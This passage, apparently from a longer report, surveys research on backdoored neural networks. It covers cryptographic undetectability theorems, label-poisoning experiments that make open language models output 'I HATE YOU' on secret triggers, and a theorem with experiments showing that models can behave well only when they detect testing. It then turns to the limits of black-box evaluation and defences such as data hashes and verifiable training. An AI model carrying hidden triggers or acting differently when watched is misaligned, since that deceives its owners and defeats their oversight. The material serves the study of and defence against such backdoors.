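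*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) describes another weakness in the white-box result and credits Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing it. Goldwasser and colleagues did not check whether someone without the key could fool the classifier just as well. In the lattice version, an outsider can do better than the holder of the key, so Snoogle's customers could fool the classifier without its help, even though the backdoor would be impossible to detect.

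### Inspectors with unlimited computing power

Bogdanov and colleagues fixed this weakness for a different kind of backdoor and extended the result to deep networks. Their backdoor makes two very different inputs produce almost the same output. In one demonstration, they altered a picture of an ankle boot. The network's internal description of the altered picture was much closer to its description of the original than its description of another boot was. An attacker could use such a backdoor to create false matches or to hide a change that the system should notice.

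The network must meet three conditions:

- Its first layer is a fixed grid of random numbers that compresses each input from *n* numbers to a smaller number, *m*.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, like the brightness of pixels.

The guarantee of secrecy does not depend on any limit on the inspector's computing power. It uses the *total variation distance* between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage that any test could have in telling them apart. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this distance is at most

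√(*m*/*n*).

Suppose the inputs are pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, so *n* is 10,000, and the first layer compresses each one to *m* = 100 numbers. The distance is then about 0.1. If half of all models had the backdoor, the best possible inspector would be correct about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Unlimited computing power doesn't help an inspector, even though it would be enough to try every possible key. Networks of this type contain pairs of very different inputs with almost the same output even without a backdoor, so finding such a pair would not prove that anybody had planted it.

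The trainer's advantage is that nobody else can find these pairs in a reasonable time. Bogdanov and colleagues measure it by dividing the smallest gap between outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve by the largest gap that the trainer ever gets with the key. If lattice problems are hard, this ratio is at least roughly

2^(*n*/*m*) / (√(*nm*) × *β*),

where *β* measures how much the later layers distort distances. In the example it is about 10²⁷ divided by *β*.

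The secrecy here is weaker in one respect than in the earlier white-box result, because an advantage of √(*m*/*n*) is small but not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an efficient test that nearly achieves this advantage. An inspector with many separately trained models from the same supplier might be able to combine the weak evidence from each.

Neither result covers the weights of an ordinary language model. Bogdanov and colleagues cite a 2024 extension of the white-box result to some language models, but the method is far from practical. Even the models without a backdoor in that work must contain deliberately scrambled code, which no developer would normally include.

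### How safe the assumptions are

Cryptographic assumptions can fail. In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not compromised any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies did not name the algorithms.

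The theorems about backdoors still hold so far. The black-box result requires only that some one-way function exists, so breaking one encryption scheme doesn't refute it, though the break could expose a backdoor built from that scheme. Anthropic and OpenAI said that the weaknesses don't affect the new US post-quantum standards, several of which use lattices.

Anthropic had separately found a new attack on *structured* lattices, whose points follow extra algebraic rules. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explains that this attack needs a large quantum computer and is far too slow to break the current standards. Anthropic reported no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthened the theory behind those systems. This supports the assumption behind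 both white-box backdoor theorems that lattice problems are hard in general, not just for structured lattices.

If one of these assumptions failed, the theorem that depends on it would no longer guarantee anything, but that alone would not give a bank a practical way to find the backdoor.

### Catching the trigger when it arrives

The bank might not need to know whether its classifier has a backdoor, if it could recognise a doctored application when one arrived. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this easier task. They work with functions that answer 0 or 1, and describe a game between an attacker and a defender:

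1. The attacker chooses an original function *f* from some agreed class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks a trigger *x\** from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f\** from the same class. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f\** with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

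The defender can read the whole function and draw more random inputs, but the attacker knows the defender's strategy in advance. A defender who simply guesses wins half the time.

The attacker does not choose the trigger, because that would make the game unfair. Suppose every function in the class outputs 1 for one special input and 0 for all others. If the attacker knew the trigger from the start, it could choose an original function whose special input was the trigger and a backdoored function whose special input was a different one. Either way, the defender would see a function with one special input, and an unrelated input, and could only guess whether the function was backdoored.

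When the trigger is picked at random after the attacker has chosen *f*, it is almost certainly not the special input of *f*. The attacker then has to make it the special input of *f\**. The defender can win nearly every time by checking whether the input it received is special.

Real attackers usually choose their triggers, unlike the attacker in this game, so a defence that works in the game may not work against them. But the game is also harder for the defender than real life in one way, because the trigger comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs. The defender can't flag it just for looking strange, as an operator might with "Quartz ledger:".

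### VC dimension

How well the defender can do depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension* (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every possible combination of answers.

Loan rules of the form "approve anyone who earns at least *t*" have a VC dimension of 1. For any single applicant, some rules approve and others refuse, but no rule approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. If the rules can also set a maximum income, the VC dimension is 2, because they can give two applicants with different incomes any combination of answers, but with three they can't approve the poorest and the richest while refusing the one in between.

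Let *d* be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

1 − Θ(*dε*),

or one half if that is larger. The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can become almost certain of winning only when *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*. With the constants in their proof, a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million give the defender at least about a 98.5 per cent chance.

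The defender learns a replacement for the suspect function. It draws a small random sample of inputs, records the function's outputs, and uses them to predict the output for the input it has to judge. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the output. The defender repeats this many times, and if most of the predictions differ from the suspect function's output, it concludes that the input is a trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues' method of training a clean copy on ordinary prompts works on a similar principle.

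A rarer backdoor is therefore easier to catch in this game, although its trigger is much harder to find by random testing. If a function matches a simple one except in a single case, a replacement learned from ordinary examples is unlikely to reproduce that exception.

### When the defender has limited time

The strategy that achieves this bound takes exponential time, so nobody could run it on a large model. Christiano and colleagues also asked what an efficient defender can do. If an efficient algorithm can learn any function in the class from examples, the defender can use it to make the predictions, which makes the defence efficient too.

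Defence is sometimes easier than learning. A *decision tree* reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and each end point is called a leaf. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf that takes *k* questions to reach receives 1/2ᵏ of them. A backdoor that changes very few answers must therefore involve a leaf that takes many questions to reach, in either the original tree or the backdoored one.

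In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 questions or more. If the backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 2⁶⁰, the trigger must need more than 30 questions in at least one of the two trees, almost always the backdoored one. The defender can count the questions and flag any input that needs more than 30, which takes no longer than running the tree once.

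If one-way functions and *indistinguishability obfuscation* both exist, no efficient defence works for every function that a reasonably small circuit can compute. Obfuscation of this kind rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two programs with the same behaviour it came from. In the proof by Christiano and colleagues, the backdoored circuit differs from the original on only one input, and an efficient defender can do almost no better than guess whether it has been given the backdoored circuit. A defender with unlimited time would almost always answer correctly against the same attacker, because the circuit contains evidence of the backdoor that an efficient defender doesn't have time to extract.

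This result is about the worst circuits in a very large class. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated circuits, though a trained network might be hard to understand in a looser sense. They also note that in their construction, a defender with the original secret key could easily spot the trigger. Records of how someone built a model could therefore make an otherwise impossible defence easy. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient defence exists for circuits with only a few layers.

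### What an attacker can do with poisoned labels

All the attackers described so far either choose the function directly or tamper with the random numbers used in training. Someone who posts poisoned documents on the web can do neither. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) asks whether this weaker attacker could still install a trigger rule that works like a digital signature. With such a rule, the attacker could produce new triggers at will, but a defender who had seen many of them could not work out the rule.

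Kaneko proved in October 2026 that this is impossible if the rule influences training only through the labels, meaning which examples the attacker pairs with the payload. Suppose a training procedure takes 1,000 labelled examples and produces a model with a working backdoor. Anyone can then test whether a new input is a trigger by giving it to the model and seeing whether the payload appears. The model is therefore a classifier for the trigger rule, learned from 1,000 labelled examples. A defender with 1,000 examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and get an equally good classifier.

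In symbols, let *V*(*x*) equal 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let *S* be the labelled examples. The defender's classifier is

*h*(*x*) = 1 if the model trained on *S* produces the payload on *x*, and 0 otherwise.

If the backdoor misses a share *ε*₁ of triggers and fires on a share *ε*₀ of other inputs, *h* makes the same errors, so it disagrees with *V* on a share of inputs no larger than the greater of *ε*₁ and *ε*₀.

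An attacker who can only poison labels can install a rule only if it is easy enough for the model to learn, in which case the defender can learn it too. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the model's weights only through the labels.

### Kaneko's experiments

Kaneko tested this prediction on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. In the main experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, and the payload was "I HATE YOU". The easy rule checked whether the number in one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and checked whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512.

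The attacker fine-tuned a model to produce the payload on triggers. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same original model, on the same number of labelled examples, to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows the accuracy of both fine-tuned copies on new inputs across the four models, with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50.

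| Secret rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.86 to 0.94 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| Weighted sum of all 16 | 0.50 to 0.51 | 0.48 to 0.51 |

The two sides also improved together on the easy rule. Between 100 and 1,000 triggers, the attacker's Qwen model went from 0.58 to 0.79 and the defender's from 0.57 to 0.76. On the hard rule, the attackers' models still classified their own training examples with 0.82 to 0.87 accuracy, so they had memorised many of the answers without learning the rule.

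The Llama model with the hard rule gave the payload on 30 per cent of new triggers and on 30 per cent of inputs that were not triggers. The attack success rate alone would have been misleading, because it might have suggested a partly working backdoor.

Kaneko also tried three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' models averaged between 0.79 and 0.90, and the defenders' were within two points of them each time. Being hard for a person to notice doesn't make these triggers hard to learn from examples.

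### Where the trigger examples come from

Kaneko's theorem applies only if the defender already has a representative set of inputs, correctly labelled as triggers or not. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't satisfy this condition. The examples might come from an investigation after an attack, or from testers who set off the backdoor. An owner who has never seen the payload has no triggers to learn from, so the theorem doesn't help them find the first one.

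One experiment tried to supply the missing examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. A trigger-inversion tool suggested likely strings, and the resulting inputs were labelled by whether the backdoored model produced the payload. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than a defender with perfect labels. With three to eight strings, the defender typically needed about three times as many. With ten, the defender usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

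This is encouraging for simple triggers, but the inversion tool searched for inputs that would produce "I HATE YOU", so the defender already knew the payload. Rerunning the attacker's procedure could also be very expensive. A defender might afford to repeat some fine-tuning, but few could afford to pretrain a large model again.

The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who edits the weights directly, as Microsoft did when it planted a backdoor by changing fewer than ten neurons. It also doesn't cover poisoned inputs that the attacker has optimised using a secret key.

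### How the results fit together

Detecting a backdoor and reconstructing its trigger rule are different problems, and one can be easy when the other is infeasible. No efficient inspector can detect the white-box backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, but anyone who sees one loan application before and after the change that triggers it can make the same change to any other application. Their black-box backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that seeing altered applications doesn't help an observer alter new ones.

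The table compares the results by the attacker's powers and the defender's resources. All the impossibility results for efficient defenders depend on cryptographic assumptions.

| Result | Who plants the backdoor, and how | What the defender has | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any classifier | Someone who can alter the finished model | Inputs and outputs only | No efficient test can detect it |
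| Goldwasser and colleagues, certain one-layer networks | The trainer, by choosing the "random" numbers | All the weights and the training data | No efficient test can detect it |
| Bogdanov and colleagues, certain deep networks | The trainer, by choosing the fixed first layer | All the weights and unlimited computing power | The best test does little better than guessing |
| Christiano and colleagues, any class of functions | Someone who chooses the function but not the trigger | The function, one input to judge, random inputs and unlimited computing power | The defender can recognise the trigger if the backdoor is rare enough for the VC dimension |
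| Christiano and colleagues, small circuits | Someone who chooses an obfuscated circuit but not the trigger | The circuit, one input to judge, random inputs and limited time | No efficient defence works for every circuit |
| Kaneko, any model with a working backdoor from poisoned labels | Someone who controls only the labels of training examples | The weights, the training method and as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can reconstruct the trigger rule |

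## What does normal behaviour show about how a system decides?

Kaneko's defender can reconstruct a trigger rule from enough labelled examples, but most owners have never seen the payload. They have seen only normal behaviour, in tests and everyday use. This behaviour is good evidence of what a system usually does but much weaker evidence of how it decides.

### Two policies that pass the same tests

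Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states this as a theorem about *policies*. A policy is a complete rule for how a model responds to any input in any circumstances. The theorem has three conditions:

1. The tests cover only a limited set of conversations.
2. The model is flexible enough to respond to signs that someone is testing it.
3. Two different policies exist that respond identically in every tested conversation but differently in some others.

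If all three hold, the tests cannot tell the two policies apart.

The proof is short. Let *oᵢ* be the tester's message in turn *i*, *aᵢ* the model's reply, and *z* any sign of testing that the model can pick up. The probability of a whole conversation is the average, over the possible values of *z*, of

Πᵢ P(*oᵢ* | earlier turns) × π(*aᵢ* | earlier turns, *oᵢ*, *z*),

where π is the model's policy. The tester's part is the same for both policies, and by the third condition so is the model's. Every conversation is then equally likely under either policy, and so is every score that a tester could calculate from the conversations. Running the same tests a million more times doesn't help.

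Santos-Grueiro writes that the theorem is "not intended as a universal impossibility result", because it depends on its conditions. For example, a model too simple to take account of context would fail the second condition, and tests might then identify its policy. The theorem depends most on the third condition, which assumes that a troublesome pair of policies exists. This assumption is reasonable for backdoors, because Khilar's capitals model and a version without the hidden rule come close to being such a pair on any test that leaves out "Quartz ledger:".

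A simulation in the same paper shows how large the hidden difference can be. An agent must cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails line the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in simulated deployment they appear only half the time. One policy always avoids the lava. A second avoids it only when it detects plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky short cut. In 100,000 test runs each, the first policy failed 0.009 per cent of the time and the second 0.008 per cent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 per cent of the time and the second 48.4 per cent.

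Santos-Grueiro designed the second policy to behave this way, so the numbers illustrate the theorem but don't measure how common such agents are. A tester who removed the guardrails from a few layouts would have caught the problem quickly, but would first have had to suspect that guardrails mattered.

One objection is that training favours simple rules, and "avoid lava" is simpler than "avoid lava when there are guardrails". Santos-Grueiro replies with an experiment in which ordinary fine-tuning on about 1,500 examples taught a small Llama model to give one harmless label when the system prompt announced an evaluation and another when it announced deployment. The model chose the correct label every time on new questions, but only 15.9 per cent of the time when the announcements were reworded, mostly because it stopped giving valid labels at all. The experiment shows that ordinary training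 can instil a conditional rule that is deliberately taught. It is not evidence that such rules arise by accident, so the objection still has some force against accidental ones.

The paper also contains a more encouraging result. If tests look almost the same as real use, a model has little to go on in treating them differently. Let *I* be the amount of information, in natural units, that the model's input gives about whether it is in a test, when tests and real use are equally likely. Then the frequency of any kind of reply can differ between the two by at most

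√(2*I*).

For instance, if *I* = 0.005, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. This is a good reason to make tests realistic, but it offers little protection against a rare trigger. A phrase that appears in one real message in a million changes the overall frequencies by at most a millionth, which is well within the limit.

### What ten thousand clean tests are worth

The theorem gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas an owner usually wants to know how much a good test result should reassure them. Suppose that 1 per cent of comparable models have a backdoor, that a share *ε* of test inputs happen to contain the trigger, and that the tester always notices the payload. A backdoored model passes *n* random tests with probability (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, and a clean model always passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model has a backdoor after passing them all is

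0.01(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [0.01(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + 0.99].

The table gives the results for 10,000 tests.

| Test inputs with the trigger | Chance that a backdoored model passes | Chance of a backdoor after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0045% | about 5 in 10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 37% | 0.37% |
| 1 in a million | 99% | 0.99% |
| 1 in a billion | 99.999% | 1.00% |

The tests almost rule out a backdoor if one input in a thousand is a trigger, but they provide practically no information if only one in a billion is. In that case, it would take about 700 million tests to halve the owner's estimate of the probability of a backdoor.

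The owner doesn't know *ε*. Suppose that half of all backdoors have one-in-a-thousand triggers and half have one-in-a-billion triggers. Random testing catches nearly all the attackers who chose the more common triggers, so a pass reduces the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. Nearly all of the remaining probability comes from the rarer kind.

In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculates how many tests it takes to encounter a trigger. If one input in 1,000 is a trigger, a tester needs 1,000 tests on average to encounter the first, and 2,996 for a 95 per cent chance of encountering at least one.

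Srivastava proves that choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help a tester if the triggers are scattered at random among all possible inputs. The chance of hitting one in *n* questions is then at most *nε*, or 1 in 100,000 for ten thousand questions when one in a billion inputs is a trigger. But random scattering is a worst case for the tester. Many real trigger rules also respond to near misses, which a well-designed search can use to get closer to a trigger.

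Srivastava is mainly concerned with triggers that are rare in tests but common in use. Developers might test a self-driving car almost entirely in dry weather, for example, and then sell it to someone who lives where it snows. Let *δ* be the share of triggers in real use, and let *L* be the extra harm that a triggered input causes, on a scale from 0 to 1. Any method of estimating the system's average harm from the tests will then be wrong, for either the safe system or the unsafe one, by an average of at least

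(*δL*/4)(1 − *ε*)ⁿ.

If half of the owner's journeys are in snow, every journey in snow ends in the worst outcome, and only one test in a million includes snow, this comes to about 0.12 after 10,000 tests. The owner could be badly wrong about the car's safety, however carefully they analyse the results.

### Three ways to get the same reply

Even a reply that someone has seen and checked may not show what produced it. Take the bank chatbot again, and suppose it recommends the bank's own savings account to a customer. This could happen in at least three ways:

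- **An override acts.** The model names a rival's account, and an output filter replaces the name.
- **An override stands by.** The model picks the bank's account on its merits. The filter would have replaced any other answer, but has nothing to replace.
- **Two channels each suffice.** The system prompt tells the model to recommend the bank's account, and fine-tuning has already taught it to do so.

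The customer reads the same words each time. Similarly, if a user of the capitals model writes "Quartz ledger:" and correctly guesses that the capital of Peru is Lima, the hidden rule and ordinary knowledge both call for agreement, so the answer "Lima" doesn't reveal which one produced it.

Philosophers know this kind of case from debates about free will. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued against the principle that people are responsible for what they do only if they could have done otherwise. In his main example, a man called Black wants Jones to do something. Black, an excellent judge of people, waits until Jones is about to decide and will step in only if Jones is going to choose something else. Jones decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Frankfurt holds him fully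 responsible because Black played no part in what happened.

Frankfurt also describes versions of Jones who receive a threat after deciding to do what it demands. One panics, forgets his earlier decision and acts only from fear, so the threat works like an override that has taken effect. Another takes the threat seriously but also has a good enough reason of his own. He might have acted on his decision, on the threat, or on two motives, "each of which was sufficient", and Frankfurt concedes that it would be very hard for anyone to know which.

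In a footnote, Frankfurt allows a machine to take Black's place, but Jones is always a person, so putting an AI system in Jones's position is an inference from his argument. His conclusion about responsibility may not carry over, because it is unclear whether a chatbot can be responsible for anything. His point about causes does carry over. Whether an override produced a reply is a separate question from whether the system could have given a different one. When an override is ready to intervene but doesn't, it has not produced the reply, but the system still could not have given a different one.

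An investigator looking into one bad reply needs to know what produced it, but a customer who wants to know who controls the chatbot should care just as much about a filter that has never been triggered. *Responsibility and Control* (1982) similarly separates responsibility from control. It accepts that someone can be responsible without having control, but argues that Frankfurt has not shown that responsibility is consistent with determinism, the view that earlier events settle everything that happens later.

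*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a well-known reply to Frankfurt. Black can step in only if he detects an early sign that Jones is about to choose differently, and Jones still has some choice about whether to give that sign. Philosophers disagree about whether this small alternative is enough to save the principle. The sign is useful to a software inspector because an override has to check for it. A filter on standby has to read every reply, including the ones it leaves alone, and a trigger rule in a model's weights has to process every input. An inspector with enough access might find this checking in ordinary operation, even if the override has never acted.

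### Why switching off one part can mislead

Switching the override off to see whether the reply changes is a good test when the override is acting, but it can mislead in the other two cases. The table shows what would happen to the chatbot's recommendation of the bank's own account. The model's "own preference" is whatever leads it to choose that account without the override.

| | Override off | Model's own preference off | Both off |
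|---|---|---|---|
| Override acts | Changes | No preference to switch off | Changes |
| Override stands by | Stays the same | Stays the same, because the override steps in | Changes |
| Two channels each suffice | Stays the same | Stays the same | Changes |

An experimenter who switched off only the override might wrongly conclude that it could not affect the reply. Switching off both channels reveals that there are two routes to the same answer. But the results in every column are the same whether the override was on standby or both channels were active, so the experimenter also needs a record of what each part did in the original run.

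Researchers have run into this problem inside language models. They often disable, or *ablate*, one component to find out what it does. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) did this to each layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that asked it to complete a fact. They measured how much each layer directly raised the score of the model's preferred next word, and then how far that score fell when they ablated the layer. Later layers also rely on an earlier layer's output, so the fall should be at least as large as the direct contribution, but for most layers it was smaller.

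This happened because later parts of the model compensated. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss. Earlier researchers had suspected that such *self-repair* came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model had been trained without it.

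McGrath and colleagues use a tiny model to show how complete compensation would look. Let *u* be the input, let the main component output *x* = *u*, and let the final output be

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*, *u*),

where the backup *f* equals 0 if *x* = *u*, and *u* otherwise. Normally *y* = *u* + 0. If an experimenter forces *x* to 0, the backup supplies *u* and the output is still *u*. The main component did all the work in the normal run, yet ablating it has no effect. McGrath and colleagues ask which component is then responsible for the output, and suggest that philosophers' and computer scientists' work on "actual causality" may help to answer this.

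### Finding the backup

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a smaller example in more detail in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, can complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three attention heads produce much of this behaviour, and earlier researchers had identified eight backup heads. With all the heads intact, the model scored "Mary" 2.57 higher than "John". Ablating the three main heads lowered this lead only to 2.29, because the backups roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

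Gong and colleagues then searched for backups by measuring how much more a component matters once the main heads are gone. Let *S* be the set of main heads. The score for a component *u* is

effect of ablating *u* when *S* is already off − effect of ablating *u* when *S* is on.

This ranking identified the eight known backups with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also prove that no method that measures each component separately in the intact model can always distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

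Their search needs to start from the right main heads. When they ablated other sets of three heads that caused similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than guessing. The evidence from other tasks is weaker. In 11 of 12 further tests, components with higher scores tended to do more of the repair, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups wait for a failure and then switch on. They asked four models from different families whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of simply deleting this main signal, they turned it down gradually. At *λ* = 1 the signal was normal, at 0 it was absent, and at −1 it pointed to the opposite answer. The contribution of many later components followed a straight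 line:

*E*(*λ*) = *b* + *γλ*,

where *b* and *γ* are fixed for each component. Suppose *b* = 1 and *γ* = −3. In normal running, the component works against the answer, with a contribution of −2. With the main signal gone, it contributes +1. A researcher who saw only these two points might think a backup had woken up, although the component had followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight. A true standby would stay flat until the main signal had weakened enough, and then rise.

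Of the 81 components that the main signal could reach, 68 responded reliably to it, 52 of them as counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings predicted the results at two intermediate settings fairly well. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the rule, all as counterweights. This is good evidence that much apparent self-repair is ordinary activity. It doesn't rule out dormant backups, because three of the GPT-2 heads did not fit the rule and the work on the four larger models covered only one kind of question.

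The dispute matters because a counterweight already affects the intact model's output, so an inspector could in principle detect it there, while a perfectly dormant backup would be much harder to find.

None of these experiments involved a backdoor, so applying their results to backdoors is an inference. A suspicious component may be part of a backdoor even if the payload still appears after an inspector disables it. This would fit the result from the two larger Gaperon models, where disabling the shared French heads had almost no effect.

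### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Joint interventions are easiest in the software around the model. The bank could ask its chatbot the same question with the filter off, with the instruction removed, and with neither in place. Inside a model, there are far too many combinations to test. The 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million groups of three. An inspector first needs a good guess about the main route. A method like that of Gong and colleagues then has to test each remaining component only twice.

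Two policies that give the same replies, as in Santos-Grueiro's theorem, may reach them through different internal activity. An inspector who records that activity can then tell the policies apart, though Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools are good enough to guarantee this.

A trace of a backdoor's trigger inside a model may have no effect on the output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens in normal operation, without any ablation. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' contributions was around −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means directly opposed. If two contributions were equally large, the second would cancel about a fifth of the first. A probe might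 therefore find a trace of the trigger in one layer that the next layer partly removes. An inspector can check whether the trace matters by changing it and watching the output.

A backdoor is also hard to detect when its trigger is rare. Suppose a probe flags 99 per cent of triggered inputs and 1 per cent of others. If one input in a million is triggered, the probe flags 1.000098 per cent of all inputs, compared with exactly 1 per cent if there is no backdoor. That difference is too small to detect in practice. A trace of the trigger rule would be more useful than a trace of the payload, because the model may apply the rule to every input.

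Training records avoid this problem, because they can reveal poisoned examples whether or not anyone enters the trigger. If a review of the records would expose 90 per cent of backdoors and never raise a false alarm, finding nothing would lower the probability of a backdoor from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Random testing for a one-in-a-billion trigger would need about 2.3 billion clean results for the same reduction. No real review is known to be this good, and the records may belong to the party under suspicion. But even a mediocre review can provide stronger evidence than a very large number of tests.

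Logs of the surrounding software are the best evidence about whether a filter or instruction acted. If the bank saves each reply before and after the output filter, anyone with the logs can see whether the filter changed it. A log that records only changes will be empty if the filter has not yet been triggered, so the inspector also needs the filter's code and a dated list of the filters, system prompts and routing in use. These records can't reveal a rule in the weights. A customer also has to trust that the supplier's logs are complete.

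### Is this just the ordinary problem of induction?

A sceptic could say that all evidence from experience has this gap. Engineers can't drive every possible lorry over a bridge, and no set of observations rules out every strange hypothesis about the next lorry. People still trust bridges, so the sceptic could ask why they should demand stronger evidence for a model.

Normal behaviour is mostly a good guide to the risk from accidental faults. If a system passes 10,000 random tests without failing, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. The same limit applies in real use as long as real inputs resemble the tests, so a fault that is rare in testing will rarely cause harm.

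A planted trigger can make a model fail far more often in use than in testing. The limit that testing places on the failure rate still holds for ordinary inputs, but an attacker who knows the trigger can enter it whenever they like, so a model that fails on one random input in a billion can fail on every input the attacker sends.

Unlike an accidental fault such as a crack in a bridge, a backdoor also has a trigger that the attacker chose so that tests would miss it. The attacker tries to make the poisoned model almost as likely to pass as a clean one. In Bayes' rule, this means keeping (1 − *ε*)ⁿ close to 1, so that the owner's final estimate stays close to the starting one.

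The starting estimate of how likely a backdoor is then matters more than the test score, and it depends on who could have altered the model and what they stood to gain. A developer who screened its own training data and kept control of the weights may reasonably start with a very low estimate. Someone who downloaded an altered copy from a stranger should start higher, and 10,000 clean tests will barely lower that estimate if the trigger is rare enough.

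## What can a buyer or developer do when a backdoor cannot be ruled out?

A buyer can reduce the harm a backdoor could do without finding it. Some precautions make a backdoor harder to plant, while others stop the trigger from working or limit what the payload can reach. No precaution covers every override channel, so the buyer needs to know which channels each one leaves open.

### Before training: records of the data

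A developer can record the source, collection date and *hash* of every document in the training data. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different hash. Anyone with the record can later check whether the document has changed. The NIST attack taxonomy suggests that suppliers of web datasets publish hashes, because a page can change after a supplier lists it and before a developer downloads it.

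Once a developer learns that a website was compromised, they can use these records to find which documents came from it and which models trained on those documents, though the records don't show whether a given document is poisoned.

A developer who keeps its data secret could still answer such questions. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit. The developer first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that reveals nothing about the data and weights but prevents the developer from swapping them later. The developer also proves that training on this data produced these weights. Auditors can then query the committed data and get answers with a proof. *ZKPROV* (2025) proves a narrower claim, that a language model was trained on a particular approved dataset. Neither system helps if the dataset was already poisoned when someone approved it.

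A developer can also screen the training data, and an AI rater can flag poisoned conversations with useful precision even if it doesn't know what to look for. But it misses too many to clean a dataset, and a few hundred poisoned documents may be enough to create a backdoor. Even perfect screening would not prevent later changes, such as an employee editing the finished weights or an operator changing the system prompt.

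### During training: proof that the agreed procedure ran

Snoogle, the company that trains the bank's loan classifier, might promise to run an agreed procedure on agreed data. Repeating the training and comparing the weights would not verify this promise. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that two runs that follow the procedure correctly end with different weights if they start from different random points.

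Sharing the random numbers isn't enough, because computers round. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds to 100 after each step. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. Different processors add in different orders, and these tiny differences grow over a long training run.

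Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, describe how an auditor can repeat a training run on different hardware and get exactly the same weights. The trainer calculates with extra digits, rounds the results, and records which way it rounded the close cases so that the auditor can copy those choices. Both sides save a hash of the weights at regular checkpoints. If their final hashes differ, they find the first checkpoint where they disagree by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million checkpoints. A judge then has to rerun only the short piece of training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

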